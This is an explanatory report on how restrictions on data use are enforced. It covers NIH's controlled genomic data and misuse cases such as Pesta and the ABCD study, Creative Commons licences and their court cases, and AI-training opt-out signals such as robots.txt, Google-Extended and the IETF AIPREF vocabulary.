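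In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Kelly, 2026), which asks the Supreme Court to take the case, Pesta's lawyer argues that NIH punished him under the July request for work that the September request allowed. The argument has some force, because the September request did propose to analyse cognitive ability separately in White and African American samples. NIH rejected it, saying that other requests were irrelevant. The appeals court did not settle the point, since it had to decide only whether the university had retaliated against Pesta's speech. But the argument does not address the other findings. Pesta called the upload an oversight, although he said that NIH had let other researchers use the same service.

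The violations that White lists all concern the approved request or the terms of the agreement, not the consent conditions on the Philadelphia data, so a consent code would not have settled whether the use was allowed. A label allowing general research would have permitted a study of ancestry and intelligence. A label allowing only health research would have excluded an ancestry study but permitted a request described as mental health research.

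NIH based its finding about the companion paper on Pesta's own final report on the July request. In it, he said he had examined the relation between polygenic scores and cognitive ability, but the approved request was about mental health. A program that compared the two texts could have flagged the difference for a committee member when Pesta closed the project in August 2020, nine months before NIH acted on it.

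### The ABCD study

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed more than 10,000 young Americans for ten years, collecting brain scans, DNA, hormone samples and answers about their health and daily lives. Its recruitment materials included a cartoon of a Black child who felt good that scientists were protecting their information. In January 2026, the New York Times article *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026) reported that fringe researchers had used NIH data on children to argue that white people are intellectually superior.

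In *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust*, Derrington identifies the sources as the ABCD study and the Philadelphia data that Pesta had used, and writes that NIH released them to outside researchers in 2018 and 2020. If the researchers received the ABCD data in 2020, NIH had already had complaints about the Philadelphia data for several months. The group produced at least 16 papers, according to Medical Brief's *Data from US study on children misused for ‘race science’*.

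The ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* informed families that an individual had given misleading information when applying for the data. Consent codes do not protect against this. A committee can ask questions or look up the applicant's earlier papers, but it still relies mostly on the application.

The letter also stressed that the data carried no names, addresses or other identifying details. That matters for privacy, but it does not address the families' main complaint, which was about how the data were used. A parent who agreed to research on brain development may object to a paper ranking racial groups by intelligence even if nobody can identify their child in the data.

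Some families were also dismayed that the study had not told them sooner. The ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?* lists the team's responses to learning of the work, including checking whether scientific journals had accepted the papers and raising responsible data use with editors. It also notes that NIH cuts off offenders, bans them from future access, and has added safeguards.

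In *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, the ABCD Study's scientists call some of the statements about them misleading, including the suggestion that they had failed to keep the data safe. They have a point, because NIH decides who gets the data. But this arrangement is awkward for families, because the scientists who made promises to them don't control access, and NIH never met them.

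The Havasupai also found out late, and their case shows that the effect of a machine-readable restriction depends on what someone chooses to encode. Software applying the broad wording of their consent form would have allowed the schizophrenia studies. If a coder had relied on what the researchers told the tribe, the code would have permitted only diabetes research, and the software would have blocked those studies. But no such codes existed in 1990, and the researchers who did the later work already had the blood.

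### Sanctions

NIH has usually responded by having users destroy the data. The next step is to suspend access. NIH suspended access for all seven researchers who went beyond their approved requests before July 2018. The suspensions lasted three months for the five whose work had otherwise stayed within the conditions on the data, and six months for the two who broke those conditions.

NIH also suspended three researchers for six months for publishing or presenting results during an embargo, although it says embargo violations do not affect protections for participants. It punished early publication as heavily as research that participants had not agreed to, and more heavily than research outside an approved request.

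Later penalties were rarer. GAO found that committees imposed them in eight of the 40 cases, for example by suspending access or requiring a plan to fix the problem, although nine cases were still under investigation in September 2024. NIH often imposed none on researchers who reported themselves and quickly fixed the problem. This leniency makes sense for an agency that relies on self-reporting.

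*Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* (Dahlquist, Nelson and Fullerton, 2023) compared the published rules of dbGaP and five newer NIH-funded platforms. Two of the platforms described no sanctions for misuse. The strictest, All of Us, can publish an offender's name and employer, and its rules mention financial or legal repercussions.

| Sanction | Who imposes it | Recorded use |
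|---|---|---|
| Destroying the data | NIH | 23 of the 38 cases up to July 2018 |
| Losing access | NIH | 14 of the 38 cases, for one to six months; three years for Pesta |
| Discipline at work | The researcher's institution | Pesta's reprimand and dismissal |
| Repaying grant money | The funder | None in NIH's list |
| Paying damages | A court, or the parties in a settlement | None in NIH's list; $700,000 to the Havasupai |

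Grants covered by NIH's data-sharing policy require compliance with it, so NIH has some leverage through funding as well as data access. But suspending access does little to deter someone who already has a copy and has finished the analysis. Pesta's three-year ban began after the paper was published. His dismissal was a far heavier penalty, and it depended on his employer's willingness to investigate.

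The agreement also binds the university. Kelly complains that it made Cleveland State responsible for the integrity of the data, yet no one else there lost a job or, apparently, even faced questions. Whatever the merits of Pesta's case, it seems odd for an institution to accept responsibility for a researcher's conduct and then act only as its judge.

Participants have the least power. The dbGaP agreement is between NIH, the institution and the researcher, so a participant whose data is misused has no contract to sue on. The Havasupai had dealt directly with the university and had a tribal government to bring a claim, but they still settled for about 1% of what they had sought. AMIA (2022), a professional association for medical informatics, urged NIH to adopt a strong policy on audits and enforcement, with civil and criminal penalties as far as the law allows.

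### Few breaches or few discoveries

Defenders of this system can point to a very low rate of recorded violations. When 27 violations had been recorded, NIH wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, none had harmed research participants. Many were clerical errors, and several came to light because researchers reported them. If misuse were common, one would expect more whistleblowers among the thousands of people who have handled the data.

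Critics say that NIH mostly finds violations that people report to it, and GAO concluded that the agency may be missing those that researchers do not report. *Research Misconduct* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, presents the Times report as a sign of a broader ethical vulnerability in a field that now collects, stores and shares so much genetic data.

The 0.1% figure is the share of approvals in which someone broke a rule and NIH found out, so the critics are right that it doesn't estimate how often researchers break the rules. If 1% of the 42,292 approved requests had led to a breach, there would have been about 420 breaches, and NIH would have recorded 38 by discovering one in eleven. The same record could therefore mean that almost everyone complies or that NIH misses most of the misuse.

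As of September 2024, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which keeps four restricted collections of genomic data, had identified no security incidents in genomic research. But misuse could have gone undetected, as one CDC centre relied on researchers to certify their own compliance and report their own misuse, according to GAO.

The Pesta case also suggests that whether misuse is discovered depends on the research topic. Outside scientists examined his paper because they found its conclusions objectionable. A researcher who strayed just as far from an approved request in a paper on sleep, say, would probably have drawn no complaints. This supports the critics' suspicion that much misuse goes undetected. It also partly supports Pesta's complaint of unequal treatment, though it doesn't excuse what he did with the data.

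NIH could narrow the disagreement by picking 300 approved projects at random and comparing each project's publications with its request. If it found no breaches, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of projects had published research outside their approval. This audit would miss unpublished uses, including most commercial ones. GAO recommended that NIH develop procedures for proactive monitoring, and NIH agreed.

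Many of the changes since then, and some before, concern who gets the data. In April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject new requests from China and five other countries, partly because it doubted whether applicants there could meet its terms. None of the 40 confirmed violations involved those countries. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, a proposed NIH policy would require repositories, at minimum, to review requests, verify identities, limit sharing with those countries and secure their systems. None of these requirements would show how approved researchers use the data.

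Reporting rules have become stricter too. According to COGR (2024), an association of research institutions, developers who work with the data must now report violations within 24 hours and send a fuller account within three business days. But the rules still rely on the people involved to come forward.

The All of Us programme requires researchers to analyse its data on its own platform, which sends an automatic alert when someone moves a large amount of data. The programme also carries out random audits and publishes descriptions of research projects. Anyone, including a participant, can ask its review board to examine a project.

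## Creative Commons licences and their record in court

Scientists must apply to NIH for controlled genomic data, so NIH knows who has a copy. By contrast, when a photographer uploads a picture with a standard Creative Commons licence, anyone may copy it on the stated terms without applying. The photographer usually never learns who has copied it. Creative Commons says people have shared tens of billions of works this way. With no committee or final report to reveal a breach, the enforcement record consists mostly of cases in which an owner happened to notice one and was willing to sue.

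The six licences combine four elements. Attribution (BY) is part of all six and requires credit to the creator. Share-alike (SA) requires anyone who shares an adapted version to put it under the same licence. Non-commercial (NC) limits the permission to non-commercial uses, and no-derivatives (ND) does not permit sharing adapted versions. A photo marked BY-NC may appear on a hobbyist's blog, with credit, but not in an advertisement.

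### The legal text, the summary and the code

Each licence has a legal text written for lawyers, a plain summary called the deed, and machine-readable code. According to Creative Commons' *Legal Code Defined*, only the legal text has legal effect. Most people read the deed and programs read the code, so both work from a simplified version of the binding terms.

The code uses a vocabulary called the Creative Commons Rights Expression Language (ccREL). Abelson, Adida and colleagues (2008) explain it in *ccREL* using the blog of Lawrence Lessig, a founder of Creative Commons. The page has an ordinary visible link to the Attribution licence, with a short tag that marks it as the licence link. A program extracts a three-part statement from this: the page, the relation "is licensed under", and the address of the licence. Other tags can supply the name and web address to use for credit.

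The program then follows the link to the licence's own page, where Creative Commons publishes the terms in the same form, so the publisher only has to state which licence applies. The entry for Attribution-ShareAlike 3.0 lists reproduction, distribution and derivative works as permitted, and attribution, share-alike and the preservation of notices as required. Abelson and colleagues abandoned the original 2002 design, in which publishers pasted a full description of the terms into a hidden comment on their own pages, because the repetition made errors more likely. For songs, videos and other files shared without a web page, they recommended embedding the licence statement in the file.

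Creative Commons' *Describing Copyright in RDF* lists only four permissions, six requirements and two prohibitions, on commercial use and on use in high-income countries. It has no term for no-derivatives (ND), so a program has to infer that restriction from the absence of "derivative works" among the permissions. A program that treated everything unmentioned as allowed, as the DUO search does with a missing modifier, would misread every ND licence.

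No term covers AI training either. A crawler can read from the code on a BY-NC photo that the licence prohibits commercial use. But Abelson and colleagues note that these prohibitions don't restrict uses that copyright law already allows, such as fair use. The code is therefore a reliable guide to what the licence permits but not to everything the law allows.

### What software could check in each element

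Attribution is the easiest condition to check by program. Under version 4.0 of the licences, reusers must give the creator's name, link to the work and the licence, and note any changes, in any reasonable manner that suits the medium. If the machine-readable code includes the creator's name, a program can find pages that show the photo without it. A person still has to decide whether a credit is reasonable, for example when it appears on the back cover of a book.

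Attribution is harder for some AI systems than for others. A chatbot that looks up web pages before it answers has a record of those pages and can link to them. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), a Creative Commons article, cites research in which leading search-enabled models gave no attribution in more than 30% of responses. When a model answers from its weights alone, it is generally impossible to trace the answer to particular training examples. For models, Creative Commons suggests that developers could link to the source of the training dataset. A program could easily check that the link exists, but a photographer whose picture is one of a billion in the dataset might not consider it credit.

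Checking compliance with a share-alike condition means establishing whether one work is an adaptation of another and whether their licences match. Software can compare the licences, but it can't decide whether a work is an adaptation, because that is a legal question. It is far from clear when a model counts as an adaptation of a photo it was trained on. A cautious developer would release any model or output based on share-alike material under the original licence.

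The non-commercial element is the hardest to check. The 4.0 text excludes uses "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Software can detect a price or an advertisement, but not a person's primary intention. The definition concerns the use rather than the user, so it is closer to the DUO code NCU than to NPU. For example, a company can print an NC photo on a poster for its staff's charity run, while a charity that sells the photo on T-shirts may well be in breach.

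No-derivatives licences allow people to convert a work to another format, so a converted photo can differ from the original in every byte and still comply. A program that compared the two files byte by byte would wrongly flag it. Image-matching software tolerates such differences and could flag a heavily edited copy for a person to review, but it would have more trouble with a light crop, which may or may not count as an adaptation.

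### A non-commercial photo in a commercial model

Suppose a photographer posts a picture under a BY-NC licence, and a company copies it, along with millions of others, to train an image generator that it sells.

The photographer's claim depends first on whether the company needed copyright permission to make the copy. Under the licence's own terms, its conditions apply only if it did. If fair use in the United States or the EU's text and data mining exception covers the training, the non-commercial condition does not bind the company. Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* concludes that copyright law often permits training.

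According to Creative Commons, the attribution, share-alike and no-derivatives conditions apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it, while the non-commercial condition applies to every use that needs permission. If the company did need permission, it therefore broke the terms when it copied the photo for a commercial purpose, even if its model could never reproduce the picture. If the photographer had chosen BY-ND, the company could have trained on the photo privately without breaking any condition. The photographer could then have brought a claim only over what the company released, and would have had to show that the model or its output contained the photo or an adaptation of it.

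A program that assembles training data could read the code on the photo, find the prohibition on commercial use and skip the photo. Creative Commons offers guidance for developers who want to be this careful, which requires every stage from copying the data to sharing the model to be non-commercial. It warns that this approach probably goes further than the law requires. No program can determine whether the training is lawful, because that depends on where the copying takes place and how a court there would treat the product.

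Some publishers have responded to AI by moving to stricter licences. Creative Commons gives the example of ACM, a society for computer scientists, which now recommends BY-NC-ND. Creative Commons still advises against such moves, and it changed little when it reviewed its licensing advice in 2026, according to *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (2026).

The advice is sound for someone mainly worried about training in countries with broad exceptions, but it somewhat understates the value of NC. Where no exception applies, the photographer with the BY-NC picture has a claim against the company that a BY licence would not give. A publisher can also restrict copying through a website's terms of use, which Creative Commons' *Content mining* mentions as a separate limit that may bind a user even when the licence does not.

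### Whether the terms bind anyone

The leading American decision concerns open-source software that programs the chips in model locomotives. Robert Jacobsen ran the project that produced it. The software's licence, the Artistic License, let anyone copy and change the code if they kept the authors' names and copyright notices and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied files from the project into a commercial product without this information.

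In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the terms of a free software licence were conditions on the permission it granted. Anyone who ignores such conditions has no permission and infringes copyright, so the owner can ask for an injunction and sometimes for damages without proof of loss. The trial court had treated the terms as promises and refused an injunction. Under that reading, ignoring them would have been a breach of contract, and a court that awards compensation for lost income has little to award for software that its author gives away. The appeals court relied on the words "provided that" in the licence, and reasoned that authors can have an economic interest in a work even when they charge nothing for it.

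Creative Commons had joined a brief supporting Jacobsen, and the decision matters to it because its licences also phrase their terms as conditions. Although Jacobsen won on the principle, the trial judge again refused a preliminary injunction when the case returned, this time for lack of evidence of harm. The two sides settled in 2010.

In *Curry v. Audax* (2006), the District Court of Amsterdam considered whether a licence binds someone who never read it. Adam Curry, a podcaster and former MTV presenter, had posted family photos on Flickr under BY-NC-SA, and *Weekend*, a gossip magazine owned by Audax, printed four of them. Audax argued that the notice "This photo is public" on the page had misled it. The court held that the licence applied without any express agreement, and that a professional publisher should have looked into the terms and asked Curry if it was in doubt.

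### What "non-commercial" covers

Deutschlandradio, a German public broadcaster, illustrated an article on its website with a BY-NC photo from Flickr, and the photographer sued. The regional court in Cologne held in 2014 that "non-commercial" meant purely private use, which ruled out the broadcaster along with most schools and charities. Later that year the higher regional court in Cologne overturned this interpretation. It found that the licence did not clearly exclude a public broadcaster, and it resolved the doubt against the photographer, who had chosen the licence.

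Deutschlandradio still lost on another point, because it had cropped the picture and cut off the photographer's name, which the licence required it to keep. Two courts in the same city spent a year on the meaning of "non-commercial" and disagreed, whereas a program could have detected the missing name by comparing the two versions of the image.

American courts have also considered whether the non-commercial element lets a non-commercial user pay a business for help. Great Minds, a non-profit publisher, released its mathematics curriculum under BY-NC-SA, and school districts paid copy shops to print it. Great Minds sued the shops, arguing that they were making money from its work. In *Great Minds v. FedEx Office* (2018), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claim because the schools held the licence, their use was non-commercial, and the text did not bar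 them from having someone else make the copies. Under Great Minds's reading, a teacher could copy worksheets on a shop's self-service machine but could not have a clerk copy them.

In *Great Minds v. Office Depot* (2019), the Ninth Circuit reached the same result. It saw no relevant difference between copying by a school's own staff and copying by a contractor on the school's instructions. By the same reasoning, a university could probably rent computers from a commercial cloud provider to train a non-commercial model on NC photos, because the provider's fee would not make the university's project commercial. The decisions would not help a provider that kept the photos to train its own product.

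### Credit and share-alike

Art Drauglis posted a photo of a canal lock on Flickr under BY-SA. Kappa Map Group put it on the cover of a street atlas of Montgomery County, Maryland, and sold the atlas with all rights reserved. Drauglis argued that share-alike required Kappa to release the atlas under BY-SA too, and that Kappa had not credited him adequately.

In *Drauglis v. Kappa Map Group* (2015), a federal court in Washington ruled for Kappa on both points. The licence distinguishes an adaptation, which changes a work, from a collection, which includes it whole alongside other material. The court treated the atlas as a collection because Kappa had reproduced the photo on the cover and the maps inside were not based on it. On this reasoning, an archive of unaltered photos is also a collection, and including one BY-SA picture does not require the compiler to license the whole archive under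 the same terms. The court did not address models trained on such an archive.

The credit, in small print on the back cover, named the photographers and abbreviated the licence to CC-BY-SA-2.0. It omitted the licence's full web address and misspelled "Commons", but the court found it sufficient. A program that looked for the address would have reported a breach, so even the easiest element to check can produce false alarms.

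### What the owners recovered

| Case | Element in dispute | Outcome | What the owner obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (US, 2008) | Credit and notices | Terms enforceable as conditions | $100,000 and an injunction, by settlement |
| *Curry v. Audax* (Netherlands, 2006) | Non-commercial | Breach | A penalty of €1,000 for any further photo; no damages |
| Deutschlandradio (Germany, 2014) | Non-commercial, credit | Breach of the credit term only | An order against the cropped version; no damages |
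| *Drauglis v. Kappa Map Group* (US, 2015) | Share-alike, credit | No breach | Nothing |
| *Great Minds v. FedEx Office* (US, 2018) | Non-commercial | No breach | Nothing |
| *Great Minds v. Office Depot* (US, 2019) | Non-commercial | No breach | Nothing |

None of these cases ended in an award of damages, and the German appeal shows why an owner may struggle to get one. German courts usually set damages at the fee the infringer should have paid, and can double it when the creator isn't named. The photographer charged nothing for non-commercial use, so the court set the fee at zero, and doubling it still gave zero.

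Six cases are a tiny sample from tens of billions of works, and they over-represent disputes that somebody thought worth litigating. Most disagreements end with an email or a private payment and leave no public record. Still, the cases consistently show that the licences are legally enforceable, which was uncertain twenty years ago. Owners mostly lost because judges interpreted the conditions narrowly.

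### Large demands over small faults

American law can be far more generous to owners than the table suggests. If the owner registered the work in time, a court may award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, whatever the actual loss. Under the licences before version 4.0, any breach also ended the permission automatically, so a blogger who credited the photographer but forgot to link to the licence could technically be an infringer and face a claim out of proportion to the mistake.

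Some people have made a business of putting photos online under an older Creative Commons licence, searching for copies with image-matching software, and demanding money from anyone whose credit is imperfect. Mistakes are common because confusion about the licences is widespread, according to Techdirt's *Beware The CopyLEFT Trolls* (2021). *Commafuckers Versus The Commons* (2023), a post on the novelist Cory Doctorow's blog Pluralistic, puts the demands at hundreds or thousands of dollars. Doctorow, a Creative Commons user for over twenty years, has received such demands himself, according to Creative Commons (2022).

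These claims are the clearest example so far of software changing how people enforce a use restriction. Image matching finds uses that an owner would never have come across, and the missing credit is easy to document. The software works equally well for a photographer with a real grievance and for someone who hopes people will make a mistake.

Creative Commons condemned the business model and published principles for enforcement after a public consultation in 2021. By its own summary, enforcement should aim mainly at compliance, owners should go to court sparingly, and they may ask for money but should not make a business of it. The *Statement of Enforcement Principles* explains that people who fear an unfairly high price for a mistake will stop using the works. The principles are not binding and, as Creative Commons' *New License Enforcement Principles for Public Comment* concedes, have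 limited legal "bite", because Creative Commons does not own the works.

Two other changes have more force. Version 4.0 automatically restores a user's permission if they fix the violation within 30 days of discovering it, but this does not apply to the many older works still under earlier versions. In 2023 Flickr changed its rules to stop people from using the site for these claims, and it can close the accounts of members who break those rules.

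Some photographers think the criticism has gone too far. An article in The Signpost (2023), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia editors, argues that asking for payment when someone ignores a licence is fair and does not make a creator a troll. This view has some support in the courts. Larry Philpot, a concert photographer who has brought many such suits, sued a news site that had used his portrait of the musician Ted Nugent without credit and earned only a few dollars from the page. In 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit rejected the site's fair use defence. If users could ignore the credit whenever little money was involved, attribution would be optional for most of the web. The 30-day period seems better, since it protects careless users and still lets owners sue those who refuse to add the credit.

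### Diversity in Faces

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset that described about a million photos of faces, partly through measurements of facial features. IBM hoped it would make face recognition more accurate across different groups of people. The photos came from a collection that Yahoo had assembled for researchers, which contained almost 100 million Flickr items under Creative Commons licences. Two months later NBC News reported that the photographers and the people in the photos had not known IBM was using the images.

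The licences gave the people whose faces IBM measured no rights to enforce, because copyright normally belongs to the photographer and they were not parties to the licences. Photographers who had chosen plain BY had already agreed to almost any use with credit. Those who had chosen NC faced the argument, described in ERCIM News, that a company in the United States could rely on fair use and disregard the restriction. The licence code on the photos would not have warned anyone, because ccREL has no term for faces or surveillance. According to *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026), Creative Commons responded at the time that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

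In 2020 two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM and companies that had obtained the dataset, including Microsoft and Amazon. They relied on a different law, an Illinois statute that requires companies to notify people in writing and get their written consent before collecting scans of their face geometry. It lets individuals sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The law protects the person whose face is scanned, so it did not matter who had taken the photos or which licence applied.

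A federal judge in Illinois let most of the case against IBM go ahead in September 2020. The cases against Microsoft and Amazon failed in October 2022, when a federal judge in Seattle found that the relevant conduct had not happened mainly in Illinois. Staff and contractors had downloaded the dataset in other states, and both companies said they had looked at it and found it unsuitable. The Illinois privacy law therefore covered a use that copyright could not, but only within the state. A Creative Commons licence applies more or less worldwide but covers only what copyright covers.

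### From CC signals to a contract

Creative Commons has gradually accepted that its licences cannot carry people's wishes about AI. Its metadata standard, ccREL, already had a field that links to non-binding guidelines for using a work. In June 2025 it proposed CC signals, a set of four standard preferences about AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the draft let creators ask developers to give credit, to contribute money or help to the creator, to contribute to the wider community that produces shared works, or to use the work only in open models. Each file could carry up to two of these preferences. The minimum for credit was to cite the training dataset.

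Creative Commons planned a first test version of CC signals for November 2025, but in December it announced two pilots instead. One, with the dataset-sharing platform Mozilla Data Collective, was meant to test some form of legal enforceability and measure which signals most affected developers. The other would add the idea of contributing to a community to RSL, a standard for machine-readable licensing terms on websites. Creative Commons' *CC Signals Implementations* lists both as active, with the Mozilla project still looking for dataset holders.

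By spring 2026 Creative Commons had turned towards binding terms. It considered adding AI conditions to a new version of its licences but decided against it. According to the organisation, the licences do not allow extra restrictions on uses outside copyright, and its trademark policy forbids describing a work with such restrictions as CC-licensed, so anyone who sees the logo can rely on the standard terms. Its users also disagree fundamentally about any control over AI uses beyond copyright, which some regard as a betrayal and others as a necessity.

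Under the new plan that Creative Commons set out in May 2026, attribution, one of the optional preferences a year earlier, "must be a requirement". Creative Commons would also develop a legally enforceable tool that libraries, archives and similar bodies could use to set conditions on access to their collections. Heavy users of data might face more conditions, and the tool would exempt uses in the public interest. In July, after a workshop with lawyers and technical experts, Creative Commons announced in *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* that it would develop the tool with a small group of such institutions before offering it to everyone.

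The result so far is a standard contract. *Advancing CC Signals* (2026) explains that an organisation would use it when offering its collection in bulk, such as through a dataset download or an API. On 2 and 3 November, Creative Commons met possible early adopters in Chicago, including the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, and the Munch Museum. According to Hollich's Creative Commons presentation *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (2026), it was still inviting organisations to join the first test, so nobody yet knows whether developers will accept the terms.

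Version 4.0 of the licences forbids anyone who passes on a work from adding terms that restrict the rights the licence grants. A museum could not simply attach "no AI training without payment" to someone else's BY photo, but it does not have to provide a fast download of its whole collection for free. The contract avoids the problem by attaching its conditions to the bulk service. The drafters will need to ensure that these conditions do not apply to each photo after the download, because they would then look very much like an added restriction.

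The educational technologist Stephen Downes argues that Creative Commons has moved from helping people get access to open content to helping copyright holders lock it down, and might as well join a consortium for digital rights management. Creative Commons replies that institutions are already closing their collections or blocking all machines, including those of researchers and archivists, because large-scale copying by AI developers costs them money. If that is the alternative, a conditional download is more open. Downes's objection is stronger where an owner would have kept a collection open but adopts the contract because it is available.

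Developers also need a reason to sign. None of the participants that Creative Commons named in Chicago was an AI developer. A company that wants clean data may accept giving credit or paying a modest fee for a bulk download, which is more convenient and better organised than pages copied one at a time. A company that dislikes the terms can still send a crawler to the collection's public website, where the contract does not apply.

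## Opt-out signals for web crawlers

Website owners who cannot get an AI developer to sign a contract can still leave instructions for its crawler, usually in robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site. Crawler operators have followed this convention since the 1990s, and the IETF published it as a standard in September 2022. The file was designed only to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch, but many site owners now also want it to keep their pages out of AI training.

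### Permission to fetch and permission to use

A robots.txt file consists of groups, each of which names a crawler and lists paths that it may or may not fetch. A museum's file might contain two:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The asterisk group applies to every crawler without its own group, so most crawlers may fetch everything except the archive. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, has its own group. Both of its rules match pages in the press kit, but the rule with the longer path applies, so GPTBot may fetch only the press kit. A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group, so if the museum replaced GPTBot's two rules with one that blocked only the online shop, GPTBot could fetch the archive.

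These rules cover access, but not what a crawler's owner may do with a page afterwards (Cloudflare, 2025). One visit can supply both a search index and a training set, so a site that wants to appear in search but stay out of training depends on companies running a separately named crawler for each purpose. Martin Thomson, a Mozilla engineer, writes in *aipref update* that this makes companies fetch the same pages several times and requires site owners to know every crawler's name and purpose. Until site owners hear about a new crawler, their default rules determine what it can access.

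Google found a way around this within the old format. Google-Extended, described in *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), looks like a crawler's name, but no crawler uses it. Google's ordinary crawlers fetch the page, and the rules under Google-Extended determine whether Google may use it to train its Gemini models. The same rules cover grounding, in which the Gemini app looks up pages while composing an answer. The museum can therefore write a use restriction as a fetching rule, but the restriction applies only to Google.

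Site owners can check whether a crawler obeys a fetching rule, but not whether its operator obeys a use restriction. If GPTBot requests a page that the museum has closed to it, the request appears in the museum's server log. The log doesn't show what OpenAI later does with a page that GPTBot was free to fetch. Thomson accepts that preferences about use therefore require even more trust than robots.txt does. Models sometimes reproduce their training data, which can reveal a violation, but developers try to prevent this for reasons other than hiding what they trained on.

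Both kinds of rule also apply only to the site that sets them. In a paper for a 2024 workshop, OpenAI called robots.txt an incomplete solution because many creators do not control the websites that carry their work. If a newspaper publishes the museum's photo online, the newspaper's robots.txt governs that copy.

### Two categories and three answers

The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group, AIPREF, nearly two years ago to give sites a standard way to state preferences about use. The group has two main drafts. Keller and Thomson's vocabulary was most recently published on 19 August 2026, and IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) covers how to attach a preference to a page. A site can send the preference in a header, a line the server sends with each page, or put a Content-Usage line beside the Allow and Disallow lines in robots.txt.

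The vocabulary has two categories, train-ai and search. The train-ai category covers changes to the weights of a model that generates content. It excludes a hospital model that only sorts eye scans into diabetic and healthy. It also excludes a chatbot that reads a page to answer a question, because this doesn't change its weights. It is less clear whether the category covers low-rank adaptation, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. Thomson raised the question about an earlier definition, and the current wording does not explicitly resolve it.

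The search category covers applications whose main purpose is to pick out material and send users to it. They must link to the original and may show excerpts only to help users judge a result's relevance, so AI-written summaries do not count as search. Permission for search includes training models on the page, as long as the company uses them only for search. The museum could write train-ai=n, search=y, and a search company could still train a ranking model on its pages. If the company later used the same model to write answers, that use would go against the museum's preference, and the museum would have no way to notice.

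To read a statement, a program splits it into labels and values and looks up each category. The value y means allowed and n means disallowed. Anything else, including a missing label, means unknown. If a page has several statements, the program combines them one category at a time. A single "disallowed" settles the matter. Failing that, a single "allowed" does, and if there is neither, the answer is unknown. This is how it works on three inputs:

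| What the program finds | train-ai | search |
|---|---|---|
| train-ai=n in robots.txt and train-ai=y in the page's header | Disallowed | Unknown |
| train-ai=no, search=y in robots.txt | Unknown | Allowed |
| No statement | Unknown | Unknown |

In the first row, the two statements conflict and the more restrictive one applies. In the second, the museum typed "no" where the format requires "n". A person would understand it, but the program treats it as if the museum had stated no preference. If the museum's hosting company also adds a header with train-ai=y, the result becomes "allowed", whereas a correct "n" would have kept it "disallowed".

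The restrictive rule applies only between statements. Within one statement, the last value for a label replaces earlier ones, so `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` allows training. Someone who adds a new preference to the end of a line and forgets to delete the old one could reverse the old preference.

A developer who gets "unknown" has to choose a default, which determines the outcome in the third row. Keller and Thomson take no position on what the default should be. They also let contracts override preferences, so a newspaper can refuse training in general and still sell a licence to one developer.

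### Why the group has been slow to agree

Keller and Thomson preface the August draft with a warning that no part of it reflects the working group's consensus, and they repeat the warning above the definitions. Their security section begins with "Preferences are not a security mechanism." An earlier version, from December 2025, gave examples of good reasons for ignoring a preference, such as making captions for deaf users, preserving old websites or detecting harmful uploads, but the August version omits them.

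The group has been cutting the vocabulary to what its members can accept. A 2025 working copy had five categories: text and data mining, AI training, generative AI training, search, and AI inference (running a finished model). A last call for objections then failed to produce consensus, according to the AI-generated *Session Summary* (2026) of a meeting in March. The editors removed the disputed terms, and the chairs asked the group to aim for a "minimum viable product". The group had planned to submit the vocabulary for publication in August 2026, but that month it produced another working draft.

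Search is the main difficulty for opt-out signals. Many publishers want to allow search but refuse all other uses that involve AI. But search engines train models to rank pages and run models on users' queries. As Thomson explains, search companies cannot guarantee that a page will rank properly if they have to exclude it from any part of that process.

Microsoft proposed regulating only what users see. A publisher could require a company to show either verbatim excerpts with a link or nothing, though the company could process the page internally as it liked. This might work for a list of links, but in a chatbot, the part that reads pages has to pass its conclusions to the part that writes the answer, and some of the content is likely to pass with them. According to the March summary, proposals to regulate AI output failed under scrutiny.

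The members also disagree about whether sites should be able to refuse every automated use, including uses not yet invented. Thomson finds the usual objection, that such a preference is too broad, unconvincing because nobody can tell site owners that they do not hold it. He acknowledges that a general refusal might have made early AI models harder to build, since training was itself an unforeseen use, but it might also have given publishers a starting point for negotiating payment.

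Participants in March also worried that a search engine could use its power to make consent to training a condition of appearing in its results. Few publishers could realistically refuse, so a preference they expressed under that pressure would be weak evidence of what they wanted.

In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) reports that by November the group was close to settling its definition of training and had provisionally agreed on most of its definition of search. Both definitions changed after a meeting at the end of August, so the published August wording is out of date. The group is still arguing about live uses such as grounding. Cooper directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre.

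### What other formats can express

Publishers have not waited for the IETF. In March 2026 the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, recommended thirteen techniques for publishers who want to opt out of data mining, according to its *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. The main formats differ in what an owner can state and whether the statement stays with a copy of the work.

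Cloudflare's Content Signals, launched in September 2025, are closest to the AIPREF design. They add a line to robots.txt with up to three yes-or-no signals. The "search" signal excludes AI summaries, as in the IETF draft. The "ai-train" signal covers training or fine-tuning any AI model, including the hospital's eye-scan classifier. The "ai-input" signal covers feeding a page into a model while it answers a question, a category that publishers and search engines in the IETF group cannot agree on.

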